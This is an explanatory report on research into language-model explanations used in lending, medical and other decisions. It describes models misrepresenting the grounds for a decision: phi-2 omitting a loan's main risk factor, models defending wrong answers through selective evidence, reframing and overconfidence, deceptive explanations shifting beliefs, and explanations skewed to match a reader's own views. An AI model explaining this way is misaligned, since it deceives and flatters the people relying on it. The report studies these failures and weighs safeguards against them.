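# Safeguards for language-model explanations used in human decisions

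## How a language-model explanation enters a human decision

A language-model explanation is prose that a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) writes to give reasons for an answer. The answer may be the model's own or come from another system, such as a program that scores loan applications. People encounter these explanations when they use a computer to help them decide whether to lend, which diagnosis to pursue, or whether to believe a worked solution to a physics problem. Many accurate predictive systems output only a number, and most people would rather read a paragraph. Lenders also have a legal reason to want an explanation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act set requirements for how lenders communicate the reasons for certain credit decisions (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Could Large Language Models work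 as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*).

A language model explains a wrong answer about as fluently as a right one. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) found that readers were more convinced by wrong answers after reading a model's case for them. They called explanations that make a wrong answer look right "adversarial helpfulness" and proposed three safeguards. Each safeguard acts at a different point between the system and the person, so the report first describes the route an explanation takes.

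### From the application to the loan officer

A loan officer might open an application and find it marked as high risk. The decision model, the system whose answer needs explaining, has already turned the applicant's details into a recommendation. A language model, called the explainer, has written a few sentences to explain it. The officer reads both and decides. A single model can do both jobs, as when someone asks a chatbot to assess an application and give its reasons.

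Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Their decision model combines five separate predictors into one probability of default. Nobody can read the reasons for that probability from the model's parameters, so they computed feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input feature raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the predicted risk. They gave the four largest to phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, along with the applicant's details and the predicted probability. The prompt asked for two or three sentences that named at least three features and described how they changed the risk.

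One loan applicant is 34, rents, earns $92,000 a year and wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The decision model put the probability of default at 94%. According to the attributions, the size of the loan was the main reason, with roughly three times the weight of the next one, while income, age and the venture purpose all lowered the risk somewhat. Phi-2 wrote a fluent paragraph that explained the high risk by age, income, home ownership and the venture purpose, without mentioning the size of the loan.

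This is a single audited case, and phi-2 is very small by current standards, so the example can't be used to estimate a failure rate. It does show where the error arose, which was after the scoring, in the step from numbers to prose. No part of the system compared the text with the numbers behind it, and an officer who saw only the score and the paragraph could not have noticed the error.

### Four kinds of explanation

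The officer could have received a very similar paragraph by other routes. What differs is the material the explainer had to work from.

A black-box explanation is based only on the question and the answer. The explainer receives the application and the words "high risk" and writes reasons to fit. Such an explanation can at best show why the answer would be right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about ordinary chatbot replies, whose supporting details give reasons for the answer but may not describe how the model reached it.

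Geng and colleagues measured how well such reasons match the real ones. They trained two credit models on 39,239 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, with 24 features per loan. Then they gave three language models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) the details of about 500 loans, including each loan's outcome and predicted probability of default, and asked for the four features that had mattered most. On average, between 6% and 23% of the features named were among the credit model's actual top four, compared with 17% expected from random picks. Geng and colleagues suspect that the language models relied on general ideas about what matters in lending, which would explain why some did worse than chance. Adding two worked examples to the prompt helped, but the best average was still only 52%.

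One kind of explanation, which Pratama and Tseng built, puts feature attributions into prose. The explainer has real attributions to report but may not report them accurately. When Geng and colleagues gave three models the full ranking of features and asked for it back, the models returned it perfectly in 2,999 of 3,000 outputs and misnamed one feature in the other. This result is compatible with the phi-2 case because the tasks were different. Geng and colleagues asked for a list of names in a fixed format, without sentences or directions of effect, while phi-2 made its errors in writing about whether each feature raised or lowered the risk.

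When the decision model is a language model, it can also be asked to explain its own answer. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) describes language models that assess loan applications directly from a written prompt and then explain their assessments. The study treats those explanations as "unverified rationales" and checks them against separately computed attributions.

The last kind is the reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model generates before its final answer. Because the trace comes first, it looks like a record of how the model reached the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, warn against reading it that way, citing earlier research in which models gave correct answers after generating traces that made no sense as reasoning. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what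 seems to be a summary of the trace, while DeepSeek R1 shows the full trace.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the decision model's answer, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) use the terms this way in *From Plausible to Actionable*, and stress that a model can give a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction or a convincing explanation that misstates the grounds for its prediction. Correctness is a separate property, and here it applies to the answer. If the model answers that an applicant is a bad risk, that answer is correct if the applicant is in fact a bad risk.

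The venture loan shows that an explanation's plausibility, its faithfulness and the correctness of the score are separate properties. Phi-2's paragraph was plausible, since most lenders think of new ventures as speculative, but it was unfaithful. The score may still have been right, because a loan as large as a year's income is an obvious worry. If phi-2 had written that the size of the loan raised the risk and the venture purpose lowered it, the explanation would have been faithful, but an experienced officer might have doubted the claim about the purpose. If the decision model exaggerates the danger of large loans and this applicant is safe, that explanation would still be faithful even though the score is wrong.

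Adversarial helpfulness concerns only explanations of wrong answers, whereas an explanation can be unfaithful just as easily when the answer is right. Ajwani and colleagues also distinguish adversarial helpfulness from overreliance, the human behavior of accepting wrong recommendations.

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still mislead people about the decision. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, an applicant's earlier default ranked sixteenth out of seventeen features because the lender's internal grade already reflected the applicant's credit history. A faithful explanation of the score would therefore leave out earlier defaults, and the officer would not learn that they had influenced the decision through the grade.

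A reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether an explanation is faithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether reading the explanation makes someone better at predicting what the model will do with a similar case. For example, a loan officer who has learned that the score depended mainly on the size of the loan should be able to predict what happens if the same applicant asks for $20,000. The researchers tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, from datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income, and used five other language models as the readers. The models' explanations of their own answers removed between 11% and 37% of the readers' prediction errors. In 5% to 15% of cases, however, the explanation was so misleading that all five readers predicted wrongly.

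A model's explanation of its own answer seems to contain a little information that another model's explanation would not. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt this, because a model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no access to information about how that process went. But when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer, the share of errors removed fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage was largest for the GPT-5 family, where the model's own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors and the other model's removed 31.7%, so most of the benefit was available from a black-box explanation.

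### Whether the reader is informed or only persuaded

A loan officer cannot run that test on every file, but researchers can measure two rates. Right-advice acceptance, written *a*, is the share of correct recommendations that people accept, and wrong-advice acceptance, written *b*, is the share of incorrect recommendations that they accept. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice, so *b* measures overreliance and 1 − *a* measures underreliance.

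If the decision model is right with probability *p*, the person judges correctly either by accepting a right recommendation or by rejecting a wrong one. The accuracy of the person's judgements is therefore

A = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

When there are only two options, approve or decline, the share of cases in which a person rightly accepts or rejects the system's answer is also the accuracy of the final decision. With five possible diagnoses, the two measures can differ, because a doctor can rightly reject the system's answer and then choose another wrong one.

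An overall acceptance rate does not show whether people accept the correct recommendations and reject the wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two times in three, with users who follow it two times in three. Their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%. If a model scores two of three applications correctly, an officer who accepts only those two recommendations gets all three right. An officer who accepts the wrong recommendation and one of the correct ones has the same acceptance rate but gets only one right.

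Suppose officers who see only the score accept 60% of correct recommendations and 40% of incorrect ones. When they also see a fluent paragraph, they accept 80% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones, an increase of 20 points in each.

| Share of recommendations that are correct (*p*) | Accuracy with the score only | Accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 52% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
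| 80% | 60% | 72% |

The difference *a* − *b* is 20 points in both conditions, so by that measure the explanation made the officers accept more recommendations without helping them tell good ones from bad. Their accuracy rises in the last row only because they accept more recommendations from a system that is usually right. If both rates rise by the same amount *d*, accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1)·*d*, which is positive whenever the system is right more than half the time. An officer who accepts everything has an accuracy of exactly *p* without reading anything. An experiment with a decision model that is usually right can therefore report that explanations improved people's accuracy when they only raised compliance.

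*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally makes the same separation, with one loss for following the system too often or too seldom and another for failing to distinguish when to follow it from when not to. The simple difference *a* − *b* is a rougher guide because it must approach zero as both rates approach 100%.

Palod and colleagues had 25 people in each condition judge AI answers to eight hard entrance-exam problems in science and mathematics. Half the answers were wrong, so *p* was 0.5. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the correct answers (*a*) and 54.2% of the wrong ones (*b*). With an added explanation of why the answer was supposedly correct, *a* was 74.0% and *b* was 58.0%. The formula gives accuracies of 53.1% without the explanation and 58.0% with it, within a point of the reported 53.8% and 58.3%. Palod and colleagues call such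 explanations "persuasive but not informative", which seems too strong for these figures, because *a* rose by much more than *b* and the difference between them widened from about 6 points to 16. However, each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, and a change of 4 points in *b* could easily be chance. There is no sign that the explanation helped people to catch wrong answers.

### Where the three safeguards act

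Ajwani and colleagues do not think that developers can train adversarial helpfulness out of language models entirely. It relies on abilities that a model needs for ordinary work, such as leaving out unimportant facts and stating things confidently. Their general advice is to avoid using language models to explain wrong answers. In a loan office, nobody knows at the time which answers are wrong, so a safeguard has to work on every file. They recommend three safeguards, which their paper does not test.

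One proposed safeguard is to give the explainer as little of the decision as possible. The idea comes from Miller (2023), who imagines two friends with good judgement in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* Bluster tells you what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it. In a loan office, the system would withhold the words "high risk", the officer would say that she was inclined to approve, and the explainer would set out the evidence in the file for and against approval. This safeguard acts at the last step, where a recommendation would reach the person. Ajwani and colleagues describe Prudence as providing evidence that supports human decisions, which leaves out the evidence against them. A tool that only supported the officer's first inclination would be a new source of one-sided reasons.

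They would also have the explainer argue for several answers, so that the officer reads a case for high risk and a case for low risk. This changes what the explainer writes in order to counter selective framing, the use of facts chosen or worded to favour one answer. It does not make the explanations more faithful, because both cases may be black-box explanations that leave out what actually moved the score.

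Finally, they would pass the explainer as many of the decision model's intermediate signals as possible, especially in difficult cases, where the decision model is more likely to be wrong. Intermediate signals are whatever the model produces on the way to its answer, such as probabilities, attributions or the activity of its internal units. Pratama and Tseng's system already passed on some of these signals, but phi-2 still reversed the direction of three features, so supplying a signal does not guarantee that the explanation will report it correctly.

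"As many as possible" applies to the explainer, not to the officer. In a footnote, Ajwani and colleagues warn that giving people too much information about the model can leave them less able to detect its mistakes. Showing the officer the table of attributions would be a different measure from giving it to the explainer, and it could fail for different reasons.

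## How a fluent explanation can support a wrong answer

An explanation can mislead a reader through selective framing even if every sentence in it is true.

### Three true findings out of five

Suppose a loan officer thinks default and repayment are equally likely before she opens a file. The file contains five findings. A finding's likelihood ratio is its frequency among applicants who default divided by its frequency among applicants who repay. A ratio above 1 is evidence of default, a ratio below 1 is evidence of repayment, and a ratio of 1 is evidence of neither. The ratios below are hypothetical.

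| Finding | Likelihood ratio for default |
|---|---|
| The loan is as large as a year's income | 3 |
| The applicant rents | 2 |
| The money is for a new business | 2 |
| The applicant has had the same employer for ten years | 1/4 |
| The applicant has never missed a payment | 1/4 |

If the findings are independent of one another within each group of applicants, the officer can multiply the ratios to get the odds of default:

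odds = 3 × 2 × 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, so the applicant is more likely to repay than default. But an explainer that has to defend "high risk" can mention only the first three findings, which gives odds of 12 and a default probability of 0.92. An explainer that has to defend "low risk" can mention only the last two, which gives a probability of 0.06. Each explanation would be accurate about the findings it included.

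The paragraph can mislead the officer even if it mentions all five findings. If it discusses the first three at length and refers to the other two only as "some mitigating factors", she may treat each of those two as if its ratio were 1/1.5 and arrive at 0.84.

An explainer can also influence the officer without changing the findings. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, divide persuasion into framing and signalling. Framing is a message that stays the same whatever the facts of the case, such as a slogan, and it shifts the reader's starting belief. A signal depends on the facts, and the reader uses it to update that belief, as in the multiplication above. Suppose every paragraph from the explainer opens with a remark about how often lenders regret their generosity, and this doubles the officer's starting odds of default. Five fairly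 stated findings would then bring her to odds of 1.5, or a 60% chance of default, and she would decline the loan if her rule is to decline whenever default looks more likely than not.

Dütting and colleagues prove that when the signals are fixed, the persuader's payoff can jump as the starting belief changes. The reader has to pick one action, so a slight shift in belief can change the decision if the reader is close to switching, while a larger shift may change nothing if they are not. An experiment with 529 people, *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), is consistent with this. The explanations seemed to help people choose between equally suitable products without changing what they believed.

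A loan officer could guard against a misleading explanation if she knew how the explainer chose its facts. In the standard theory of persuasion, the reader knows the sender's rule for revealing information, so she can work out what an omission implies. A loan officer reading a fluent paragraph usually knows no such rule.

### What Ajwani and colleagues measured

In a 2024 experiment, Ajwani and colleagues had language models defend wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions, each with five options. For each question, the researchers chose a wrong answer that they considered only slightly worse than the right one. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to argue for "trouble" as the answer to "What does the government sometimes have too much of?", when the options also included "control". The researchers also used 600 pairs of sentences, where the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows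 from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The models had to defend "neither" when one of the other labels was right.

The results cover explanations written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and an early version of Claude. The researchers instructed the models to convince the audience that the wrong answer was "definitely correct". For the commonsense questions, three crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated how convincing each wrong answer was before and after they read the explanation. They could choose 1 (another answer is obviously better), 3 (another answer is comparable and both are acceptable) or 5 (obviously the best answer). They also rated whether the explanation's facts were correct, again up to 5.

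| Explainer | Convincingness before | Convincingness after | Change | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | +0.57 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | +0.06 | 3.86 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 | +0.10 | 4.04 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but only the first, at about 0.6 of a standard deviation, is large enough to matter. The others are around 0.1 or less. GPT-4's high correctness score suggests that its explanations persuaded people mostly with statements they believed were true.

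The three figures in the "before" column should be close together, because nobody had read an explanation at that point, yet they differ by up to 0.78, which is more than the effect of any explanation. Readers of GPT-4's explanations also ended up the least convinced of the three groups. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that arguing for a wrong answer raises its rating, but it can't show that GPT-4 was the most persuasive explainer.

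The experiment has other limitations. The average rating before any explanation was already close to "both are acceptable" or above it, so the raters had not found most of these answers absurd. The experiment therefore tested close calls, which makes it a fair model of a difficult loan application but not of an obvious mistake. Raters answered the second question on the same screen as the explanation, and some may have raised their score because they inferred from the layout that they should. A comparison with an empty or uninformative explanation would have helped to settle this, and Ajwani and colleagues propose it as further work. They also report low agreement among the raters.

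Three language models repeated the rating task. Two, Vicuna-33B and WizardLM-70B, gave the wrong answers higher scores after the explanation, while Mixtral-8x7B did not. The models' scores did not correlate significantly with the human scores. The published convincingness scores are also identical to two decimal places for all three explainers, even though their texts differed. This part of the study is therefore hard to rely on.

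### The persuasion strategies and the prompt

Ajwani and colleagues listed ten persuasion strategies and had GPT-4 Turbo identify them in the explanations. The table gives the range across the three explainers for the six most common strategies.

| Strategy | What the text does | Commonsense questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage framing | Stresses where the answer beats the others, without proving it | 79–90% | 20–37% |
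| Selective evidence | Cites support and plays down contrary evidence | 67–79% | 43–67% |
| Selective fact presentation | Gives only the facts that fit the answer | 67–72% | 37–56% |
| Reframing the question | Shifts what the question means | 48–57% | 92–95% |
| Confidence manipulation | Expresses more certainty than the case allows | 38–65% | 62–78% |
| Detailed scenario building | Describes a situation in which the answer would fit | 28–63% | 7–30% |

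Reframing is the least obvious of these. In one pair, the first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, and the second describes two boys throwing pebbles into a body of water. The second follows from the first. GPT-4's explanation for "neither" was that the second sentence was accurate but not comprehensive, since it left out the clothes and the path. This correctly answers a different question, whether the second sentence repeats everything in the first. Appeals to authority and analogies, by contrast, appeared in no more than 5% of explanations.

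The prompt behind these counts asked for certainty, and Ajwani and colleagues concede that this may explain the confident tone. For the commonsense questions, it also told the model not to acknowledge that other options were possible and asked for a sentence on why each one was wrong, which practically requires comparative advantage framing. The study has no counts for explanations of correct answers, where Ajwani and colleagues expect the same strategies to appear, so a strategy's presence can't be used as a warning that the answer is wrong. They also did not test which strategies influenced the raters.

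Ajwani and colleagues tested whether the models reach wrong answers by reasoning along an alternative route. They described a simple branching tree in text, with an answer at the end of each branch, and asked the models to find the path to a different answer. When the points along the branches were named with random characters, every model except the GPT-4 versions scored zero. Even GPT-4 failed on nearly half of the trees with six branches of six steps. Ajwani and colleagues infer that the persuasion depends more on wording than on deduction. The test supports this inference only weakly, because following random symbols is a different skill from arguing about governments and trouble. The models are also older, so the result is little evidence of how current ones reason.

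### Deceptive explanations against honest ones

Ajwani and colleagues did not test explanations of right answers, and had no group that was told only which answer the model favoured. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) included both comparisons in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They recruited 589 Americans to judge 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its own verdict, and the participant could revise the rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had written by completing "This is true because" or "This is false because". Explanations were deceptive if they defended the wrong verdict.

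Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did. The difference was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 points for false ones. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance. If people already leaned towards the truth, honest explanations had less room to move their ratings further in that direction, which may explain the difference.

A wrong verdict without any explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the wrong verdict alone produced about 70% of the total shift in belief.

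The quality of the argument had some effect on readers. Danry and colleagues sorted the explanations by whether the verdict would follow if the stated reasons were true. When it did not follow, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than when it did, but the researchers found no clear difference for true headlines. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected by the deceptive explanations. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

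This experiment tests wrong explanations in general, because the deceptive texts could contain plain falsehoods. The researchers also selected these texts for quality from a larger batch, so unselected explanations might well have less effect.

### Wording in medical decisions

A model's explanation can be factually correct and still give a doctor the wrong impression. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines rhetorical misalignment by comparing an ideal reader, who weighs the information in a text perfectly, with a real person, who reacts to the way the text presents it. The text is rhetorically misaligned if the person's decisions have a lower expected payoff than the ideal reader's. Such a text can still be useful, because the person may make better decisions with it than without it.

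In one study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the United States medical licensing examination. After answering each question, they read an analysis by one of eight language models and could then change their answer. Across 939 trials, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the models, participants switched from the right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of trials. This rate was 6.6% for the worst model, a small one, and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

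People abandoned a correct answer in 5.6% of the trials in which the model had reached the same answer, compared with 10.3% of those in which the model was wrong. One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax was hearing normally and had no other trouble, but changed the answer because they read in the analysis that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, the tendency to give too much weight to a possible harm.

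These switches don't isolate the effect of wording, because each model determined both the content and the phrasing of its analysis. Some may also be ordinary second thoughts, since nobody in the study reconsidered an answer without reading an analysis. When Cheng and colleagues coded participants' reasons for changing their minds, the most common pattern, in 58.9% of the coded cases, was deference to the AI as an expert source, which could happen with any wording.

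To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues replaced the human readers with simulated ones. They rewrote a pool of facts for each question in neutral language, so that weight loss described as "a red flag" for cancer became a symptom "associated with malignancy". Each of the eight models then expressed these facts in its own words. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.1 to simulate two readers, one instructed to reason by probabilities and the other to show common human biases.

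| Model that wrote the text | Disagreement between the readers, same facts | Disagreement, model chooses the facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6% | 18.0% |

For the strongest models, the two readers hardly ever disagreed when the facts were fixed. Disagreement became common once the models also chose which facts to include, which suggests that selection is the larger problem for them. Wording seems to matter more for small models, but this is uncertain. The probability-minded reader scored 92.3% on GPT-5.1's texts and 80.1% on those of Llama 3.1 8B. It should have scored about the same on both if they conveyed the same information, so the smaller model probably dropped or garbled some of the facts. The evidence here that wording alone changes decisions therefore comes from simulated readers,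 one of which was told to be biased, and it applies mainly to weak models.

### Reasons that match the reader's own

An explainer can also choose its reasons to suit the person reading them. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, first had 167 people make decisions without help and estimated from these how much weight each person gave to different features. In the main part, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then decided. The prediction was always the original one. The explanation mixed the AI's weights with the participant's own:

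displayed weight = α × user's weight + (1 − α) × AI's weight

At α = 0 the explanation shows what the AI relied on, at α = 1 it shows what the participant would have relied on, and values in between mix the two. For example, a credit model might give the size of a loan a weight of 0.7 and its purpose 0.1, while a loan officer gives them 0.2 and 0.6. At α = 0.75 the displayed weights are 0.325 for size and 0.475 for purpose. The officer reads that the model relied most on the loan's purpose, as she did, although purpose had little influence on the model's decision.

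Participants agreed with the AI more often at α of 0.75 and above when judging whether someone earned over $50,000 and whether someone would want a second date. In the dating task, even an α of 0.25 had an effect. When participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, their agreement with the AI didn't change significantly, but their trust and satisfaction rose. Afterwards, 71.8% objected to adjusting explanations in a high-stakes task like this one, and 95.2% said that people should be told about it.

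Such an explanation misrepresents the AI's reasons, although everything it says about the loan, the date or the defendant can be true. Yang and colleagues describe these manipulations as potentially "inaccurate but still plausible". The method therefore combines an unfaithful explanation with selective framing. It is closer to flattery than adversarial helpfulness is, because an adversarially helpful explanation need not match anything the reader already believes.

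All of these experiments used a fixed text for each decision, so they leave out models that argue back when a reader questions them.

### Whether developers can guard against it

The models in the 2024 experiment argued for wrong answers with little or no resistance. Ajwani and colleagues argue that developers can't fully prevent this because it relies on abilities that ordinary explaining also needs, such as selecting facts and restating a question. Some researchers even defend deliberate selection. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, review their own trials of a system that predicts how an explanation will influence a user and biases what it shows to lead the user to a better decision. The system guides users towards the decision the AI suggests, so it can only help if that suggestion is good.

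The premise about shared abilities seems right, but it gives the conclusion little support, because a developer can restrict how a model uses an ability without removing it. Tone is the clearest example. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict people's incomes and students' results and explain its predictions. They changed only the final instruction, asking for a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. The texts differed measurably in persuasive language, but the prediction stayed the same in 56 of 58 income cases and 55 of 58 student cases. A developer can evidently make a model's explanations calmer, though in this experiment the calmer wording did not make people's decisions more accurate.

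The selection of findings is harder to control. If the loan file had a sixth finding with a ratio of 1.05, leaving it out would change the probability of default by about one percentage point, and most readers would prefer the shorter text. Leaving out the ten years with one employer raises the probability from 43% to 75%. A guard that permits the first omission and blocks the second needs a rough estimate of how much each finding matters. A black-box explainer can base this estimate only on general knowledge, and the decision model usually provides a better one.

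Ajwani and colleagues are more hopeful elsewhere in the same paper, suggesting that defending against a finite set of strategies could largely solve the problem. The two claims are compatible, since "largely" is less than "fully". But they also expect explanations of right answers to use the same strategies, in which case the defence would weaken those explanations too. If it made people 10 percentage points less likely to accept right recommendations and 10 points less likely to accept wrong ones, and the decision model were right 80% of the time, people's accuracy would fall by 6 points.

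Since nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, a safeguard has to apply to every explanation. It could require each explanation to include the strongest finding against its answer. In the loan example, this would lower the officer's estimate from 92% to 75%, still well above the 43% that the whole file supports.

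## What explanations do to people's decisions

People usually follow a recommendation more often when it comes with a one-sided explanation. This improves their decisions when the recommendation is right and worsens them when it is wrong, by amounts that vary between experiments.

### Gains and losses from the same explanation

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an image classifier, which was right about ten and wrong about two. Some people saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions behind the prediction, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images.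 The table shows the change from unaided accuracy in percentage points.

| Help | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Because there were only two possible answers, this means that the written explanation increased acceptance of correct advice by 4.8 percentage points and of wrong advice by 6.5 points, compared with the prediction alone. People who read the explanation still had the largest overall gain, because the classifier was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same with a weaker classifier, adding the explanation would do more harm than good below about 58% accuracy.

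The extra loss on wrong predictions is barely statistically significant (p = 0.035), and each person saw only two wrong predictions. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between the kinds of help. They also note that their prompt may have encouraged GPT-4V to sound confident.

An experiment with 257 medical students in China had a similar result. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave each student 15 written cases, each with five possible diagnoses. The students divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and then divided the points again. A random half of the students also read clinical reasons for the advice, which was right 73.4% of the time. "Accuracy" here means the probability a student gave to the right diagnosis, so it can rise without the student changing their first choice.

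In Khanna and colleagues' study, the reasons raised accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong, but the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper gives three sets of figures. The abstract gives changes of +4.3 and −4.6 points, the main results table gives +6.3 and −4.9, and the text beside the table gives +6.0 and −4.4. The paper also reports an overall gain of about 3.2 points, which fits the table better than the abstract. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, so the abstract's figures would produce an overall gain of only 1.9 points.

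People can rely more on an AI without a measurable change in their accuracy. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people each make 20 decisions about incomes or students' results. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Reliance differed between the conditions (p = 0.03), but accuracy did not differ measurably (p = 0.44). Only the neutral explanations clearly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone, so an explanation evidently doesn't need persuasive language to make people follow a prediction. Reliance seemed to fall again with the extremely persuasive explanations.

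The unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence than it may seem. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if people accepted 5 percentage points more of both its right and wrong predictions, their accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. More worryingly, an exploratory analysis found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which suggests that people with explanations were worse at telling when to trust the AI. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

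### How much the recommendation does by itself

The recommendation usually has a larger effect than the explanation. In the mole experiment, the wrong prediction alone accounted for 14.6 of the 21.1 points that people lost. The pattern is even clearer among the medical students. In cases where the AI was wrong, students whose first diagnosis was right had given that diagnosis an average probability of 79.9%. They gave it 35.7% after seeing the wrong advice without reasons and 21.3% after seeing it with reasons. The advice alone therefore lowered the probability by about 44 points, and the reasons lowered it by another 14. This matches Danry and colleagues' result for news headlines.

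In the introduction to the medical-student paper, the 14-point loss is for students who were unsure of their diagnosis, but in the detailed results it is for students who had been right. A designer who wanted to protect the most vulnerable readers would need to know which group had the loss.

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how reliable the students must have thought the AI was. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis the probability *q*, and an AI that is right with probability *μ* then recommends it. If the AI's mistakes fall evenly on the four wrong diagnoses, the student's new probability should be

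q·μ / (q·μ + (1 − q)·(1 − μ)/4)

For *q* = 40% and *μ* = 73%, this is 88%, so a student who goes up to 95% is treating the AI as though it were right 88% of the time. On average, the students treated right advice as 83.9% reliable without reasons and 88.2% reliable with them. For wrong advice, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%. All four are above the true rate, so the students trusted the AI too much even without reasons. The gap between right and wrong advice was 8 points without reasons and 9 points with them, so the reasons increased the students' trust without making them noticeably better or worse at telling right advice from wrong.

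Some students saw a single diagnosis from the AI, and others saw its probabilities for several. When the AI was wrong, adding reasons lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 among those who saw a single diagnosis. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty made the explanations more harmful. But the students who saw probabilities were more accurate without reasons, and they remained more accurate with them, giving the right diagnosis 11.6% of the time compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single diagnosis.

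In a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that runs competitions for social enterprises, most of the AI's influence on evaluators also came from its recommendation rather than its reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, had 72 experts and 156 students and recent graduates screen 48 entries to a competition on health equity. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, or with the recommendation and its reasons. Evaluators agreed with GPT-4's recommendation 54% of the time when they hadn't seen it, 73% when they had, and 75% when they also saw the reasons.

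Nobody knows for certain which entries deserved to pass, so this experiment can't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. Lane and colleagues used ratings by outside judges instead. In their early analysis, evaluators with the bare recommendation chose better entries than either of the other groups. A later version covering all 3,002 decisions, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than without it. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes Lane and colleagues as finding that bare recommendations improve decisions and explanations do not. These accounts leave it unclear whether a recommendation with an explanation was better than no AI help, but the explanation did not improve on the recommendation alone in any of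 them. The 2025 version also mentions signs that explanations led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional entries.

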